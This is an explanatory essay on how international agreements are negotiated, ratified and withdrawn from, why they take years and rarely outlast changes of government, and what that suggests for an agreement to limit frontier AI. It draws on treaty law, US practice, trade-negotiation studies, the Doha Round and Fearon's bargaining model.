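# Why international agreements are slow to negotiate and hard to keep when governments change, and what this means for AI

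## How international agreements are made, approved and ended

An international agreement is a set of promises between governments, usually written and usually binding in international law. States have long used agreements to cut tariffs or limit weapons, and some governments and researchers now discuss using them for artificial intelligence (AI). An agreement that would benefit every party can still take years to conclude, and all of them go without the benefits until then. It also may not outlast the government that signed it, even though it formally commits the state, including later governments.

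Trade-style agreements, in which states exchange specific commitments, are especially slow to negotiate and hard to keep when governments change. The North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) was one. So was the 2015 Iran nuclear deal, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), under which Iran accepted limits on its nuclear program in return for relief from sanctions. Looser agreements can attract wide support more easily. The 1992 UN climate convention set out principles and reporting duties but left the specifics for later, and at US insistence its emissions aim for richer countries was not legally binding. The US Senate approved it the same year by voice vote, without opposition, according to Just Security's *Legal and Practical Implications of the U.S. Withdrawal*.

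### The stages of an agreement

Talks start with a mandate, the instructions that set out what a government's negotiators may offer and what they must obtain. A government can stop the process by withholding the mandate. In the United States, the president now negotiates alone. In August 1789, George Washington went to the Senate in person for advice on treaties with Native American nations in the South, but observers reported that he left vowing never to do it again. Presidents soon stopped asking for advice during talks, according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Law and Agreements* (2023). Senators now generally consider a treaty only once its text is finished.

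Any government can walk out of a negotiation. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets the default rules for negotiating a treaty and for the later stages. Normally, every state that helped draft a text must consent to adopting it. At a large international conference, two thirds of the states voting can adopt a text, but no state has to join the treaty afterwards.

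States then sign the treaty. Signing binds a state immediately only if the parties intended it to. Most modern treaties also require ratification, the step by which a state formally accepts that the treaty binds it. Between signing and ratifying, a state must not do anything that would defeat the treaty's purpose, but this duty ends if the state makes clear that it does not intend to join. If a government signed a treaty but never ratified it, its successor can therefore drop the treaty just by announcing that it does not intend to join.

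Domestic approval comes between signature and ratification. A legislature can reject an agreement or never vote on it, and a leader who expects to lose the vote can decline to submit it, as happened in the United States with the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate agreement. Ratification can take decades. The United States ratified the 1948 Genocide Convention in 1988 and the 1966 covenant on civil and political rights in 1992.

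An agreement enters into force under the conditions set in its text, often after a certain number of states ratify it. If the text sets no conditions, every state that negotiated the agreement must consent to be bound, so any one of them can block it. The Vienna Convention opened for signature in May 1969 and entered into force in January 1980. The United States has still not ratified it, though American courts and officials generally treat much of it as customary law that binds states anyway. Governments can also apply an agreement provisionally while they wait. A maritime boundary agreement between the United States and Cuba went to the Senate in 1978, and in 2023 the executive branch was still applying it provisionally through a series of two-year arrangements.

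Some agreements schedule a later review of their terms, and some have a sunset clause, which ends the agreement on a set date unless the parties renew it, so a government can end the deal by declining to renew. Amending an agreement requires the parties to agree again, and often to get approval at home again. By default, an amendment to a treaty among many states binds only the states that accept it. A state that rejects the amendment can keep the old terms for itself, but it cannot stop the others from changing the terms among themselves. A party can usually withdraw without the others' consent.

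### Leaving under international law

Under the basic rule in Article 54 of the Vienna Convention, a state may leave a treaty in the way the treaty itself allows, or at any time if all the other parties consent. Many treaties let a party withdraw after a period of notice. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examined how a range of arms and environmental treaties end and found none with conditions that would terminate the whole treaty; their exit terms mainly regulate how a single state withdraws. Some restrict withdrawal, such as the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires a departing state to cite extraordinary events. A notice period of four months would be fairly short, at the 28th percentile of the 86 agreements that Koremenos and Nau analyzed in 2010.

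Under Article 56 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a party may not leave a treaty that has no exit terms unless the parties evidently meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave. A party leaving on either ground must give at least twelve months' notice.

Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties deliberately limits when a state can leave a treaty because circumstances have changed. The parties must not have foreseen the change, the old circumstances must have been an essential basis of their consent, and the change must radically transform their remaining obligations. A state cannot use the article to escape a treaty that sets a boundary, or rely on a change caused by its own breach. A change of government through an election would be unlikely to qualify, because parties expect elections. A state also cannot use its domestic law to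 justify failing to carry out a treaty. Under Article 60, however, a serious breach of a two-sided treaty by one party entitles the other to suspend or end it.

These rules determine whether a withdrawal is lawful, but they don't physically stop a state from leaving. The United Nations does not recognize North Korea's withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty as legitimate, as Finke notes, but North Korea has built nuclear weapons anyway. The rules also apply only to binding agreements, so a government can drop a purely political promise without breaking treaty law.

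### The four American forms

What a US president needs in order to join an agreement, and what a successor needs in order to leave, depends on the form.

| Form | Approval needed | Binding in international law | Who can end it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article II treaty | Two thirds of the senators voting | Yes | In modern practice the president alone; the law is unsettled | UN climate convention |
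| Congressional-executive agreement | Ordinary majorities of both houses | Yes | Congress can order an end; presidents also claim the power | NAFTA |
| Executive agreement | No vote of Congress on it | Yes | The president | Paris climate agreement |
| Political commitment | None | No | The president | Helsinki Accords of 1975; JCPOA |

American lawyers often use "executive agreement" more broadly, for any binding international agreement that skips the Senate's two-thirds vote, including those that both houses of Congress approve. The Congressional Research Service cites estimates that executive agreements in this sense make up more than 90% of US international agreements. Article II treaties are the exception, partly because 34 senators can block one when all 100 vote.

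The Senate can also approve a treaty with conditions. If it attaches reservations, the president must accept them or abandon ratification. If it changes the text, the other parties must agree to the new wording. In the 1790s, the Senate approved the Jay Treaty only on the condition that an article on trade with the British West Indies be suspended. Britain agreed, but a less accommodating partner could have reopened negotiations on the whole treaty.

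Presidents have considerable freedom to choose the form an agreement takes. The State Department lists eight factors to weigh, including Congress's preference. When opponents of NAFTA argued in court that it should have gone to the Senate as a treaty, a federal appeals court held that this was a political question that judges could not decide. Custom narrows the choice in some fields. Arms control agreements have mostly been treaties, and a 1961 statute generally bars militarily significant limits on US forces or armaments without a treaty or further legislation.

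Political commitments are the hardest to track, although US law has required the executive branch to report and publish the more significant ones since 2023. Anderson (2026) reports in *Why We're Suing the State Department Over International Agreements* that the legal publication *Lawfare* is suing the department for failing to disclose both binding agreements and non-binding instruments, and that in August 2026 a federal court let nearly all of the suit proceed.

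### Fast track

Until the 1930s, Congress set tariffs itself. In 1934 it let presidents negotiate tariff cuts in trade agreements and put them into effect, within limits, without a further vote. By the 1960s, negotiators were mostly bargaining over matters such as health standards and customs procedures, which could require changes to American law. Only Congress can make those changes, but a foreign government has little reason to offer its best terms if Congress can then amend the agreement.

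Fast track, which Congress created in 1974 and later renamed trade promotion authority, addresses that problem. The Congressional Research Service's *Trade Promotion Authority (TPA)* (2022) explains how it works. Congress first sets negotiating objectives, and the president must notify and consult Congress before, during and after the talks. In return, the bill that puts the agreement into effect is guaranteed a vote. Members must introduce it, committees cannot hold it indefinitely, debate has a time limit, and each house votes yes or no by simple majority, with no amendments.

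The guarantee is incomplete because Congress can deny the fast procedure if it finds the consultation inadequate, and either house can change its own rules at any time. Members have also demanded changes to some agreements before taking them up, so the ban on amendments moves part of the bargaining earlier. Still, by December 2022 Congress had approved every agreement that presidents had submitted under fast track. Sixteen of the 17 trade agreements it approved after 1979 used this procedure, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Votes on Free Trade Agreements and Trade Promotion Authority*. That record probably makes the procedure look slightly more reliable than it is, since a president can hold back an agreement that looks likely to lose.

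Fast track is temporary, and the last authorization expired on July 1, 2021. Presidents have since made more use of "mini-deals", trade agreements that Congress has not specifically approved. Another report by the Congressional Research Service explains that the legal basis for these deals is uncertain. Without Congress, the deals cannot change American statutes.

### Can a president leave alone?

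The US Constitution says how to make treaties but not how to end them. In 1798 Congress canceled four treaties with France by statute. For most of the 19th century the president and the legislature shared the power to end treaties, but in the 20th century presidents increasingly acted alone.

US courts have mostly declined to decide whether a president can end a treaty without Congress. When President Carter ended the defense treaty with Taiwan, Senator Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress sued. The Supreme Court ordered the case dismissed in 1979 without a majority opinion. Four justices thought the dispute was a political question that courts should not decide, and a fifth thought it was too early to rule because the Senate itself had not objected. In 2002 a district court dismissed a similar suit by 32 members of Congress over withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.

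The mainstream legal view, as Just Security summarizes it, is that the president may leave a treaty if international law permits the exit and neither the Senate's consent nor a statute restricts it. Justice Department lawyers claimed broader presidential power in 2020, concluding that Congress could not even make the president wait 120 days before leaving the Open Skies Treaty. Harold Koh, a former State Department legal adviser, argues instead for a "mirror image" rule, under which leaving an agreement would take a degree of legislative approval comparable to joining it. Nevitt and Patel (2026), in *Can a President Unilaterally Withdraw—and Rejoin—the UN Climate Treaty?*, find Koh's theory compelling but note that no court has squarely adopted it.

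The Constitution gives Congress power over foreign commerce, which is an additional argument for requiring its consent before a president leaves a congressional-executive agreement. The Justice Department still concluded in 2018 that the president could leave NAFTA without asking Congress. No court tested that opinion because a new agreement replaced NAFTA first.

In practice, the open questions have restrained presidents very little. On January 7, 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum, published in the Federal Register as *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), that covered more than 60 bodies and agreements. They included the climate convention, which the Senate had approved without opposition. No other country has ever left that convention, and the US exit is due in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for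 Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026). US membership in the Paris Agreement, which never went to the Senate, has been less stable. President Obama joined it, Trump left, President Biden rejoined and Trump left again.

Gouverneur Morris, one of the framers of the US Constitution, warned in 1787 that "no body will trust us" if the country kept changing its policies. The framers gave the Senate the power to approve treaties partly because its members serve long, staggered terms. Luke Schumacher quotes Morris's warning in *Trump's Iran Deal is Built to Fail* (Jerusalem Strategic Tribune, 2026) and argues that treaties are still politically hard to leave, noting that Trump has threatened to leave NATO but has not done so. The climate withdrawal counts against that argument, though a single exit cannot show that making an agreement a treaty makes no difference.

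### The United States and other countries

The United States is a useful case to study because it was a party to both NAFTA and the Iran deal, and its separate legislature and regular changes of president make it easy to see how agreements can be slow to negotiate and hard to keep. Its withdrawals have also left an unusually full public record of legal opinions and lawsuits. Finke estimates that American AI models are about seven months ahead of those of China, the next closest state, so an agreement to limit advanced AI could hardly work without the United States.

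Parliamentary systems make agreements easier to approve. The government usually controls the legislature, because it needs the legislature's support to stay in office, so a prime minister who signs a deal can normally get it approved. But the next government usually has the same control and can use it to reverse course. Canada ratified the Kyoto Protocol under a Liberal government in 2002, and a Conservative government announced in 2011 that Canada would withdraw.

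## How long negotiations take and what lengthens them

Trade negotiations that succeed usually take two to three years, though the range is wide. Moser and Rose (2012), in *Why Do Trade Negotiations Take So Long?*, studied 88 regional trade agreements from 1988 to 2009. They searched news archives for when governments announced that talks would begin and when they announced a deal. The gap averaged 28 months.

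Moser and Rose used a Cox proportional hazards model to find out what lengthens talks. The model estimates how much each factor raises or lowers the chance that talks still under way will conclude at any given moment. It assumes that each factor multiplies this chance by the same amount throughout the talks, but makes no assumption about how the chance otherwise changes over time.

The paper gives its results as coefficients, which convert into these percentages:

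| Difference between negotiations | Chance of concluding at any given moment |
|---|---|
| Twice as many countries | About 36% lower |
| Countries from more than one region | About 50% lower |
| Countries twice as open to trade, measured as trade relative to GDP | About 50% higher |
| Countries with twice the average income | About 19% higher |

The statistical evidence is stronger for the first two effects than for the others. In a version of the model that only compared two-party talks with larger ones, the two-party talks concluded at about 2.8 times the rate. Moser and Rose were surprised to find that the amount partners already exported to each other had no measurable effect on how long talks took.

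Negotiating an agreement often takes less than half the time needed to bring it into effect. Hutt's *With Brexit in mind, just how long do trade deals take* cites figures compiled by Caroline Freund and Christine McDaniel for the Peterson Institute for International Economics. The United States took about a year and a half on average to agree 20 bilateral trade deals, but more than three and a half years to reach the implementation stage. The deal with Jordan took four months to agree and a year and a half to implement. The Panama deal took more than three years to agree and eight and a half to implement, partly because of American concerns about Panama's labor practices and tax transparency. Talks with Panama began under President George W. Bush, and the deal took effect under President Obama. During a wait that long, a new government can take office and reject the agreement before it binds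 the state.

### New commitments and domestic politics

Trade deals among democracies tend to take longer to negotiate when they require commitments the countries have not made before. *Seal the Deal?* (Lechner and Wüthrich, 2016) examined 198 trade negotiations since 1990, using each country's earlier agreements to estimate its opening position and to measure how far a new deal went beyond what it had already accepted. The version published in 2018 compared 152 possible provisions. Talks among democracies took an average of 279 days longer for each additional tenth of these provisions that required new commitments. The study found no such effect among less democratic countries. Lechner and Wüthrich argue that unfamiliar commitments provoke opposition at home, which elected leaders cannot ignore. Provisions on investment, services and intellectual property caused the most delay.

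The evidence that distant opening positions lengthen talks is weaker. In the 2016 draft, countries whose positions were far apart were less likely to start talks, but their talks did not last longer. In the 2018 version, countries whose past agreements were completely different negotiated for 145 days longer than countries with an average difference. Both versions cover 198 negotiations, so the result probably depends on how the researchers set up the model.

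Studies also disagree about the effect of domestic constraints, the institutions that can block a government's decisions. *On the Path to Trade Liberalisation* (Mölders, 2016) found that these constraints lengthen negotiations, and that deeper agreements take longer to negotiate and ratify. But talks also took longer when the countries were less democratic, even though democracies tend to have more constraints. An earlier version of the study (Mölders, 2012) found the delay mainly at ratification.

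*Seeking Domestic Approval* (Wüthrich, 2020) examined how long 270 trade agreements took to ratify and found no effect from an agreement's depth or the number of domestic institutions with a veto. Strict formal requirements and a larger number of partner countries did slow ratification. Wüthrich suggests that negotiators anticipate trouble at home and deal with it during the talks. If so, domestic opposition can delay an agreement without causing a difficult vote. The most consistent finding in this research is that having more countries involved slows both negotiation and ratification.

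### What the averages leave out

Moser and Rose included only agreements that governments had signed and reported to the World Trade Organization (WTO), which administers the main global trade rules. Such a sample would leave out talks that were never concluded, such as those on a transatlantic trade agreement that the United States and the European Union opened in 2013. A Cox model can use unfinished talks by recording that they have lasted at least a certain time, but only if the researcher includes them in the data. Lechner and Wüthrich correct for the fact that some countries never start negotiating with each other, but they still measure duration only for talks that ended in a signature.

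The true expected wait at the start of a negotiation is therefore longer than 28 months, and some talks never produce an agreement. The estimated effects could also be wrong. If large groups fail more often than small ones, a sample of successes understates how much a large group reduces the chance of a deal.

These studies also count from the public announcement that talks will begin, when governments may already have spent years deciding whether to negotiate. All the samples consist of trade agreements, and negotiators on a new subject would lack the hundreds of earlier texts that trade negotiators can borrow from.

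### Many parties and one package

A group of *n* parties contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, and any pair may have a dispute to settle. The 12 countries that signed the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement, in 2016 form 66 pairs, and the 166 members of the WTO form 13,695. The work of negotiating grows more slowly than the number of pairs, because most pairs have little to argue about and countries with similar interests often bargain as a bloc.

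The decision rule can matter more than the number of pairs. WTO members normally decide by consensus, so a decision passes only if no member present formally objects. If each member independently had a 99% chance of accepting a text, three members would all accept it 97% of the time, but 166 members would do so only 19% of the time. A proposal that almost every member likes can therefore still fail, although these figures are only an illustration because real governments influence one another.

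Global trade talks have generally, but not always, taken longer when more countries took part. The WTO's predecessor, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, held eight rounds of negotiations. Moser and Rose list 23 participants in the first, in 1947, which cut 45,000 tariffs in six months. The Kennedy Round of the 1960s had 62 participants and took 37 months. The Uruguay Round, which began in 1986, had 123 participants and took 91 months. But the round of 1950–51 had 38 participants and took only seven months, while the Dillon Round a decade later had 26 participants and took 22 months. Later rounds also covered far more than tariffs, and eight rounds are too few to separate the effect of more countries from the effect of a longer agenda.

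In the ninth round, which began in Doha, Qatar, in November 2001, WTO members combined the consensus rule with a "single undertaking". The WTO's summary, *The Doha Round in brief*, explains the principle as "Nothing is agreed until everything is agreed". Members had to accept or reject virtually every item as one package.

Negotiating several subjects as a package lets countries trade concessions across them. A country that wants to export more food may have little to offer in farm talks, but it can open its market for industrial goods in return. A package also protects a country from giving up something on one subject before it has received anything on another. However, a dispute over one subject can hold up all the rest, including those on which members already agree.

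### The Doha Round and the fisheries agreement

Members first planned to finish the Doha Round by January 1, 2005, and later aimed for the end of 2006. In July 2008, ministers from around 40 countries met in Geneva for nine days to settle the main terms for agriculture and industrial goods. A breakthrough seemed close on July 25, but the talks collapsed on July 29.

The immediate cause of the collapse was a disagreement between the United States and India over how far imports would have to rise before developing countries could temporarily raise farm tariffs under a proposed safeguard. Poor preparation also contributed. The safeguard had been in the draft texts since 2004, but ministers had never discussed its principles or commercial effects before that meeting, and negotiators had not even agreed on its purpose. The package covered so many subjects that ministers had paid little attention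 to a mechanism that could block the whole round.

At a conference in Nairobi in 2015, ministers could not agree to reaffirm the Doha mandate. Wilkinson, a scholar of trade governance, describes the result as a shift from universal deals to deals among smaller groups of members. Members have never formally closed the round, but they have taken some subjects out of the package and finished them separately. The first was an agreement on customs procedures, concluded in 2013. Any member could still block it, and in July 2014 India blocked its formal adoption to obtain better terms on public food stocks. Members adopted it only in November.

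Many governments pay part of their fishing fleets' costs, which encourages overfishing. Talks on limiting these subsidies began in 2001 as part of the WTO's Doha Round. Members adopted the *Agreement on Fisheries Subsidies* in June 2022, more than 20 years later. It bans subsidies for illegal, unreported and unregulated fishing, for fishing overfished stocks (unless the subsidy helps to rebuild them), and for fishing in parts of the high seas that no regional body manages. By the WTO's count, it was only the second multilateral agreement its members had reached since the organization began in 1995.

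The WTO's Agreement on Fisheries Subsidies entered into force on September 15, 2025, after two thirds of the members had ratified it and almost 24 years after talks began. Members reached a deal in 2022 partly by leaving out the hardest subject, the wider subsidies that let fleets grow too large and catch too much. They promised to keep negotiating on those, under pressure from a deadline in Article 12. If members do not adopt comprehensive rules within four years of the agreement's entry into force, the whole agreement ends unless the WTO's General Council decides otherwise.

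The second phase of the WTO's fishing subsidy talks is deadlocked, and the deadline is September 15, 2029. Trade β Blog's *Chair calls for WTO fish subsidy talks to be more concrete, detailed* (2026) reports that members are holding three weeks of exploratory meetings in autumn 2026 so that proper negotiations can restart in 2027. Subsidies for fishing in distant waters are likely to take up much of that time. Forty-two members, which account for almost 20% of the world's sea catch, have not ratified the first agreement. They include Indonesia, the second-largest fishing nation, which argues that the proposed new rules would violate the UN Law of the Sea.

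Those that ratified have begun to carry out the agreement, but slowly. According to the WTO's *Members review 34 notifications, share experiences at Fisheries Subsidies Committee* (2026), only 28 members had submitted any of the required information by late October 2026.

Long talks also have to survive changes of government. After the 2022 deal, the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) said the United States would pursue "additional ambitious disciplines" on subsidies. SeafoodSource's *WTO talks to recommence as US, Indonesia, India oppose current fish subsidies* reports that the United States has since joined India and Indonesia in opposing the current proposals, and links the American position to new priorities in President Trump's second term. India and Indonesia want assurances for their small-scale fisheries. A negotiation that lasts 25 years spans several American presidencies,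 and under a consensus rule any one of those presidents can block an agreement.

### Two fast agreements

Some agreements take only months, even with many countries involved. After a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine on April 26, 1986, the Soviet government did not announce the accident until monitors in Sweden had detected the fallout. Government experts from about 60 countries met in Vienna that July and August and drafted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. The members of the International Atomic Energy Agency adopted it on September 26, five months after the explosion, and it entered into force a month later.

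Urgency clearly helped, but the convention was also easy to accept. It requires a state to tell others about a nuclear accident that could spread dangerous radiation across a border. This is a small burden for a government, and every government benefits from receiving such warnings. The agency had already published guidelines on the subject in 1985, which gave the experts a starting point. They made notification voluntary for accidents involving nuclear weapons, which avoided the most sensitive military question. Only three states had to accept the convention for it to take effect.

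The American, British and Soviet governments had been negotiating over a full ban on nuclear tests since 1958 when they agreed on the Partial Test Ban Treaty in 1963, and disarmament talks had touched on the subject even earlier. The final negotiations in Moscow took only ten days, from July 15 to July 25, and the treaty was in force by October.

The main obstacle in the test ban negotiations was underground testing. Seismic instruments could not reliably tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted inspections on Soviet territory. By early 1963 it was asking for seven inspections a year, while the Soviet Union offered at most three. The Moscow talks moved quickly because the three governments set this problem aside and banned only tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, which each side could detect from outside the other's territory.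 France and China had not taken part in the talks, and neither joined the treaty.

### Is it mostly political will?

Robert Volterra, an international lawyer, argues in PoliticsHome's *Negotiating trade deals doesn’t have to take this long* that political will affects the length of trade talks far more than anything else. Volterra cites the replacement for NAFTA, which took 13 months, and a trade agreement between Japan and the United Kingdom, which took three months. An Asia-Pacific agreement among 15 countries took eight years, which Volterra attributes largely to a lack of will.

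Both fast deals were unusually simple to write, so they don't show whether political will or simplicity made them fast. Volterra points out that the NAFTA replacement largely restated the Trans-Pacific Partnership, and the Japan-UK agreement borrowed heavily from one that Japan already had with the European Union. The slow example had five times as many parties as the NAFTA replacement. The argument also risks being circular, because if the speed of a deal is the only evidence of whether governments were willing, no case could count against the claim.

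A fairer test needs signs of political will that do not depend on the outcome. One is the timing of elections, since a president near the end of a term has a reason to finish. Hutt reports that, in the Peterson Institute's count, US deals signed in a presidential election year took about 40% less time than others. That supports Volterra, but the figure is uncertain because the count covers only 20 deals, and presidents may hurry talks that are already going well.

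In April 2025, President Trump paused high new tariffs for 90 days and urged other countries to make deals before they returned. Peter Navarro, a White House adviser, spoke of 90 deals in 90 days. *Trade Deals Need More Than Ninety Days* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2025) reports that two days before the deadline, the administration had signed a deal with the United Kingdom and reached a preliminary one with Vietnam. It puts the usual length of trade talks at 917 days. The British agreement was five pages long, and most of it listed subjects for later negotiation. The administration badly wanted deals and had a strong threat in the tariffs, but it signed the British one in time mainly by postponing so much.

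Governments in the fisheries talks say they are willing to reach an agreement but still cannot finish one. After the November 2026 meetings, the chair concluded that members still had the political will to finish, Trade β Blog reports. Such statements probably mean little, and political will is probably also not enough when 166 governments must accept costly new rules. A government can sincerely want an agreement and still prefer no agreement to the one being proposed.

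The cases support a weaker claim than Volterra's. Talks make no progress if an essential government does not want a deal, and governments that do want one can speed up the talks, but often by narrowing the agreement. The Test Ban is the clearest case, because the parties and the subject stayed the same while the pace changed. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had made both superpowers more eager to reduce tensions, but in early 1963 they still could not agree on inspections. They reached a treaty that summer by leaving out the ban on underground tests, which was the part that required inspections. Underground testing continued, and the United States conducted more nuclear tests after the treaty than before it. The UN General Assembly adopted a full ban in 1996, but that treaty has not entered into force because 44 named states must all ratify it first.

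## Why governments hold out for better terms

A government holds out when it refuses an acceptable deal in the hope that the other side will concede better terms. Two governments that both want an agreement can delay it for years this way. The political scientist James Fearon argues in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998) that the temptation to hold out is greatest when both sides expect the agreement to last.

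Earlier theorists had concentrated on cheating. They modeled cooperation between states as a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which both players do better if they cooperate than if neither does, but each does better still by cheating while the other cooperates. Cooperation can survive if the players care enough about later rounds that the threat of retaliation outweighs the gain from cheating. Political scientists call this concern for later rounds the shadow of the future, and many concluded that a longer shadow makes agreements more likely.

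Fearon objects that states must choose an agreement before they can enforce it. Negotiators can write a trade or arms treaty in many ways, and governments rank the versions differently. If governments expect the treaty to last, each has more to lose by cheating, so the treaty is easier to enforce. But whoever gets the better terms will also keep them for longer, so each government has more reason to hold out for them.

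Fearon's model has two phases. In the first, two states bargain over two deals, and each state prefers a different one. Every day without a deal hurts both, and the standoff lasts until one gives way, which economists call a war of attrition. In the second phase, the states play a repeated prisoner's dilemma under the deal they chose, and if either detects cheating, cooperation ends for good.

### A worked example of delay

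These numbers are illustrative and are not Fearon's. Two governments can conclude a deal that yields 10 a year in total. The one that holds out longer gets 6 a year and the one that concedes gets 4. Each side loses *c* = 1 for each year of deadlock. Both discount future income at *r* = 0.05, or about 5% a year. Once in force, the deal collapses at a constant rate of *q* a year, so its expected life is 1/*q* years.

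1. An income of 4 a year, discounted at rate *r* and ending at rate *q*, is worth 4/(*r* + *q*) today. A government can have this by conceding. The winner's share is worth 6/(*r* + *q*), so the prize for outlasting the other side is 2/(*r* + *q*).
2. Waiting costs a government *c* a year in losses from the deadlock. It also postpones the 4/(*r* + *q*) that the government could have by conceding now, which costs another 4*r*/(*r* + *q*) a year.
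3. Suppose the other side concedes at rate *h*, meaning that its chance of giving way in any very short period is *h* times the length of that period. Waiting then earns 2*h*/(*r* + *q*) a year on average.
4. A government is indifferent between waiting and conceding when the gain equals the cost: 2*h*/(*r* + *q*) = *c* + 4*r*/(*r* + *q*). Multiplying both sides by (*r* + *q*)/2 gives *h* = *c*(*r* + *q*)/2 + 2*r*.
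5. Both sides concede at this rate, so the first concession arrives at rate 2*h*, and the expected delay is 1/(2*h*).

The model requires indifference because a government would abandon any plan to concede later that the other side could predict. If one government were sure to give way next June, the other would wait until then, so the first would do better to concede today. A standoff can last only while neither side knows when the other will give way.

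| | Short-lived deal | Long-lived deal |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of collapse, *q* | 0.25 a year | 0.05 a year |
| Expected life | 4 years | 20 years |
| Prize for outlasting the other side | 6.7 | 20 |
| Rate at which each side concedes, *h* | 0.25 a year | 0.15 a year |
| Expected delay | 2.0 years | 3.3 years |
| Value of the deal to the side that gets 4 a year | 13.3 | 40 |

The longer-lived deal takes 1.3 years longer to conclude. A government that holds out for better terms on that deal ends up with 40 on average, the same as if it had conceded on the first day, because the delay destroys as much value as the government could expect to gain from those terms.

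The example assumes that the risk of collapse begins only when the deal takes effect. If the opportunity could also disappear at the same rate during the talks, each side would concede faster, at 0.75 a year for the short-lived deal and 0.25 for the long-lived one. The difference between the two deals would then be larger.

Governments that expect an agreement to last do not always hold out for long. In one of Fearon's examples, the stakes are small compared with the cost of deadlock, and leaders discount the future by 10% a year. Even in the slowest equilibrium, the two sides have about a 63% chance of agreeing within a year.

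### When the weaker side complies

Suppose the side with 4 a year could gain 20 once by cheating, which would end the deal. It complies only if the rest of the deal is worth at least as much, so 4/(*r* + *q*) must be at least 20. It therefore cheats on the short-lived deal, which is worth 13.3, and complies with the long-lived one, which is worth 40. It breaks even at *q* = 0.15, which gives the deal an expected life of 6.7 years. A deal with that life takes 2.5 years to conclude.

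Governments can foresee this. If they expect the other side to cheat, they have little reason to bargain hard over terms that will never apply. The two-year delay for the short-lived deal therefore holds only if something else prevents cheating. Otherwise, Fearon expects governments to discuss how to monitor a deal, issue vague declarations or not negotiate at all. If an agreement is shortened to get it signed quickly, governments may expect cheating and see no point in signing it.

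A more even split and better monitoring also make compliance easier, without prolonging the standoff. If each side got 5 a year, both would comply with a deal expected to last five years. Better monitoring reduces the gain from cheating because the other side can respond sooner. If inspections cut that gain from 20 to 10, even the four-year deal would hold.

### What an expected change of government does

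Fearon lists elections and unstable governments among the reasons states discount the future. In the example, they raise *q*. Suppose the deal would otherwise collapse at a rate of 0.05 a year. One country votes every four years, its opposition has an even chance of winning, and an opposition government would have an 80% chance of leaving the deal. That adds 0.5 × 0.8 ÷ 4 = 0.1 a year to *q*. The deal's expected life falls from 20 years to 6.7, and the weaker side is only just willing to comply. If the other country's politics are the same, *q* reaches 0.25 and the expected life falls to four years.

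A shorter expected life for a deal mostly harms compliance. As the expected life falls from 20 years to four, the expected delay in reaching the deal drops by 40%, but the value of keeping it drops by two thirds. A country can lose out even if its current government is sincere, because its partner also considers what the next government will do.

Assuming a constant rate of collapse ignores the fact that elections fall on known dates. Negotiators may wait for the result if each side expects the vote to improve its bargaining position. Simsek and Yildiz (2014) show in a formal model that such optimism can delay a deal before an election. An approaching election can therefore prolong a standoff, even though the terms of a deal should be less worth fighting over when the deal is expected to end sooner.

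A new government can also renegotiate a deal instead of leaving it. *Reelection and Renegotiation* (Buisseret and Bernhardt, 2018) models talks before and after an election, in which the first deal stands unless both governments accept new terms. Voters may prefer a tougher party if they think the foreign government would concede more, but generous terms make them favor a party that will preserve the deal. A foreign government therefore has reason to offer a friendly incumbent good terms shortly before a vote, to help it stay in office. A hostile incumbent has reason to avoid such a deal, because it would help friendlier opponents. A close election makes agreement more likely when the incumbent is friendly and less likely when it is hostile.

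In the same model, expectations about the next government do not affect whether the two sides reach a first deal, provided the talks do not affect how people vote. This challenges the simple arithmetic above, but the model assumes that the project brings separate benefits before and after the election. Many real agreements require sacrifices at the start, such as closing a factory or dismantling equipment, and a government that must make them has good reason to consider who will be in power later.

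### When neither side knows the other's costs

In the worked example, each government knows how much deadlock hurts the other. In practice, a government usually has private information about how much deadlock hurts it, and it has a reason to understate the harm, because a state that can wait longer can demand more. Its statements are therefore hard to believe. Actually waiting is more convincing, since a state that was suffering badly would find it too hard to keep waiting.

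In a second version of Fearon's model, the better deal is worth 1 a year more than the worse one, and deadlock costs each state between 1 and 2 a year. Each state knows only its own cost. A state with cost *c* holds out for (1/*r*) × ln[*c*/(2(*c* − 1))] years, where ln is the natural logarithm. At a discount rate *r* of 10%, a state with a cost of 2 concedes immediately, one with a cost of 1.5 concedes after about four years, and one with a cost of 1.2 concedes after 11. Halving the discount rate doubles these times, so it is still true that states that care more about the future hold out longer.

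This version also explains the standoff better. When both sides know everything, the model is equally consistent with one of them conceding on the first day, and holding out brings no gain on average. With private information, states that suffer little from delay do gain from holding out, and the delay reveals which states they are.

### Compromise and side payments

The model's most restrictive assumption is that only two deals are possible. In the long-lived version of the worked example, an even split would be worth 50 to each side, while each can expect 40 from a standoff. One government could also take 6 a year and pay the other 1. If governments can offer any division and know each other's costs, standard bargaining models predict an immediate agreement, whatever the discount rate.

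Fearon acknowledges this and gives two reasons why standoffs may persist. New offers can be hard to make, because a leader must first win over ministries and interest groups at home. And when governments have private information, one that quickly accepts half may look unable to hold out. Theory does not settle how much this matters. Under some fairly narrow assumptions, delay disappears as governments lose less by waiting, the opposite of Fearon's result, while under others it grows without limit.

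Governments can also offer each other gains on one issue in return for concessions on another, as in the Doha Round. *The Rational Design of International Institutions* (Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal, 2001) predicts that states will link more issues when the gains from one issue go mostly to a few states, even though one state could then hold up the whole package.

When more than two states negotiate, one that holds out risks being excluded. During talks on the Single European Act of 1986, which led to the European single market, France and Germany raised the possibility of a free trade area between themselves whenever negotiations with Britain stalled. Fearon notes that this risk discourages holding out, as a higher discount rate would. The risk is a much weaker deterrent when the state's participation is essential or when agreement requires consensus, as in the WTO.

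### Deadlines

A deadline limits how long a standoff can last, but it also gives each side a reason to save its concessions for the end. Simsek and Yildiz describe last-minute agreement as one of the most robust patterns in bargaining. They attribute it to optimism, because each side expects to be in a stronger position later and neither has to test that belief until the deadline.

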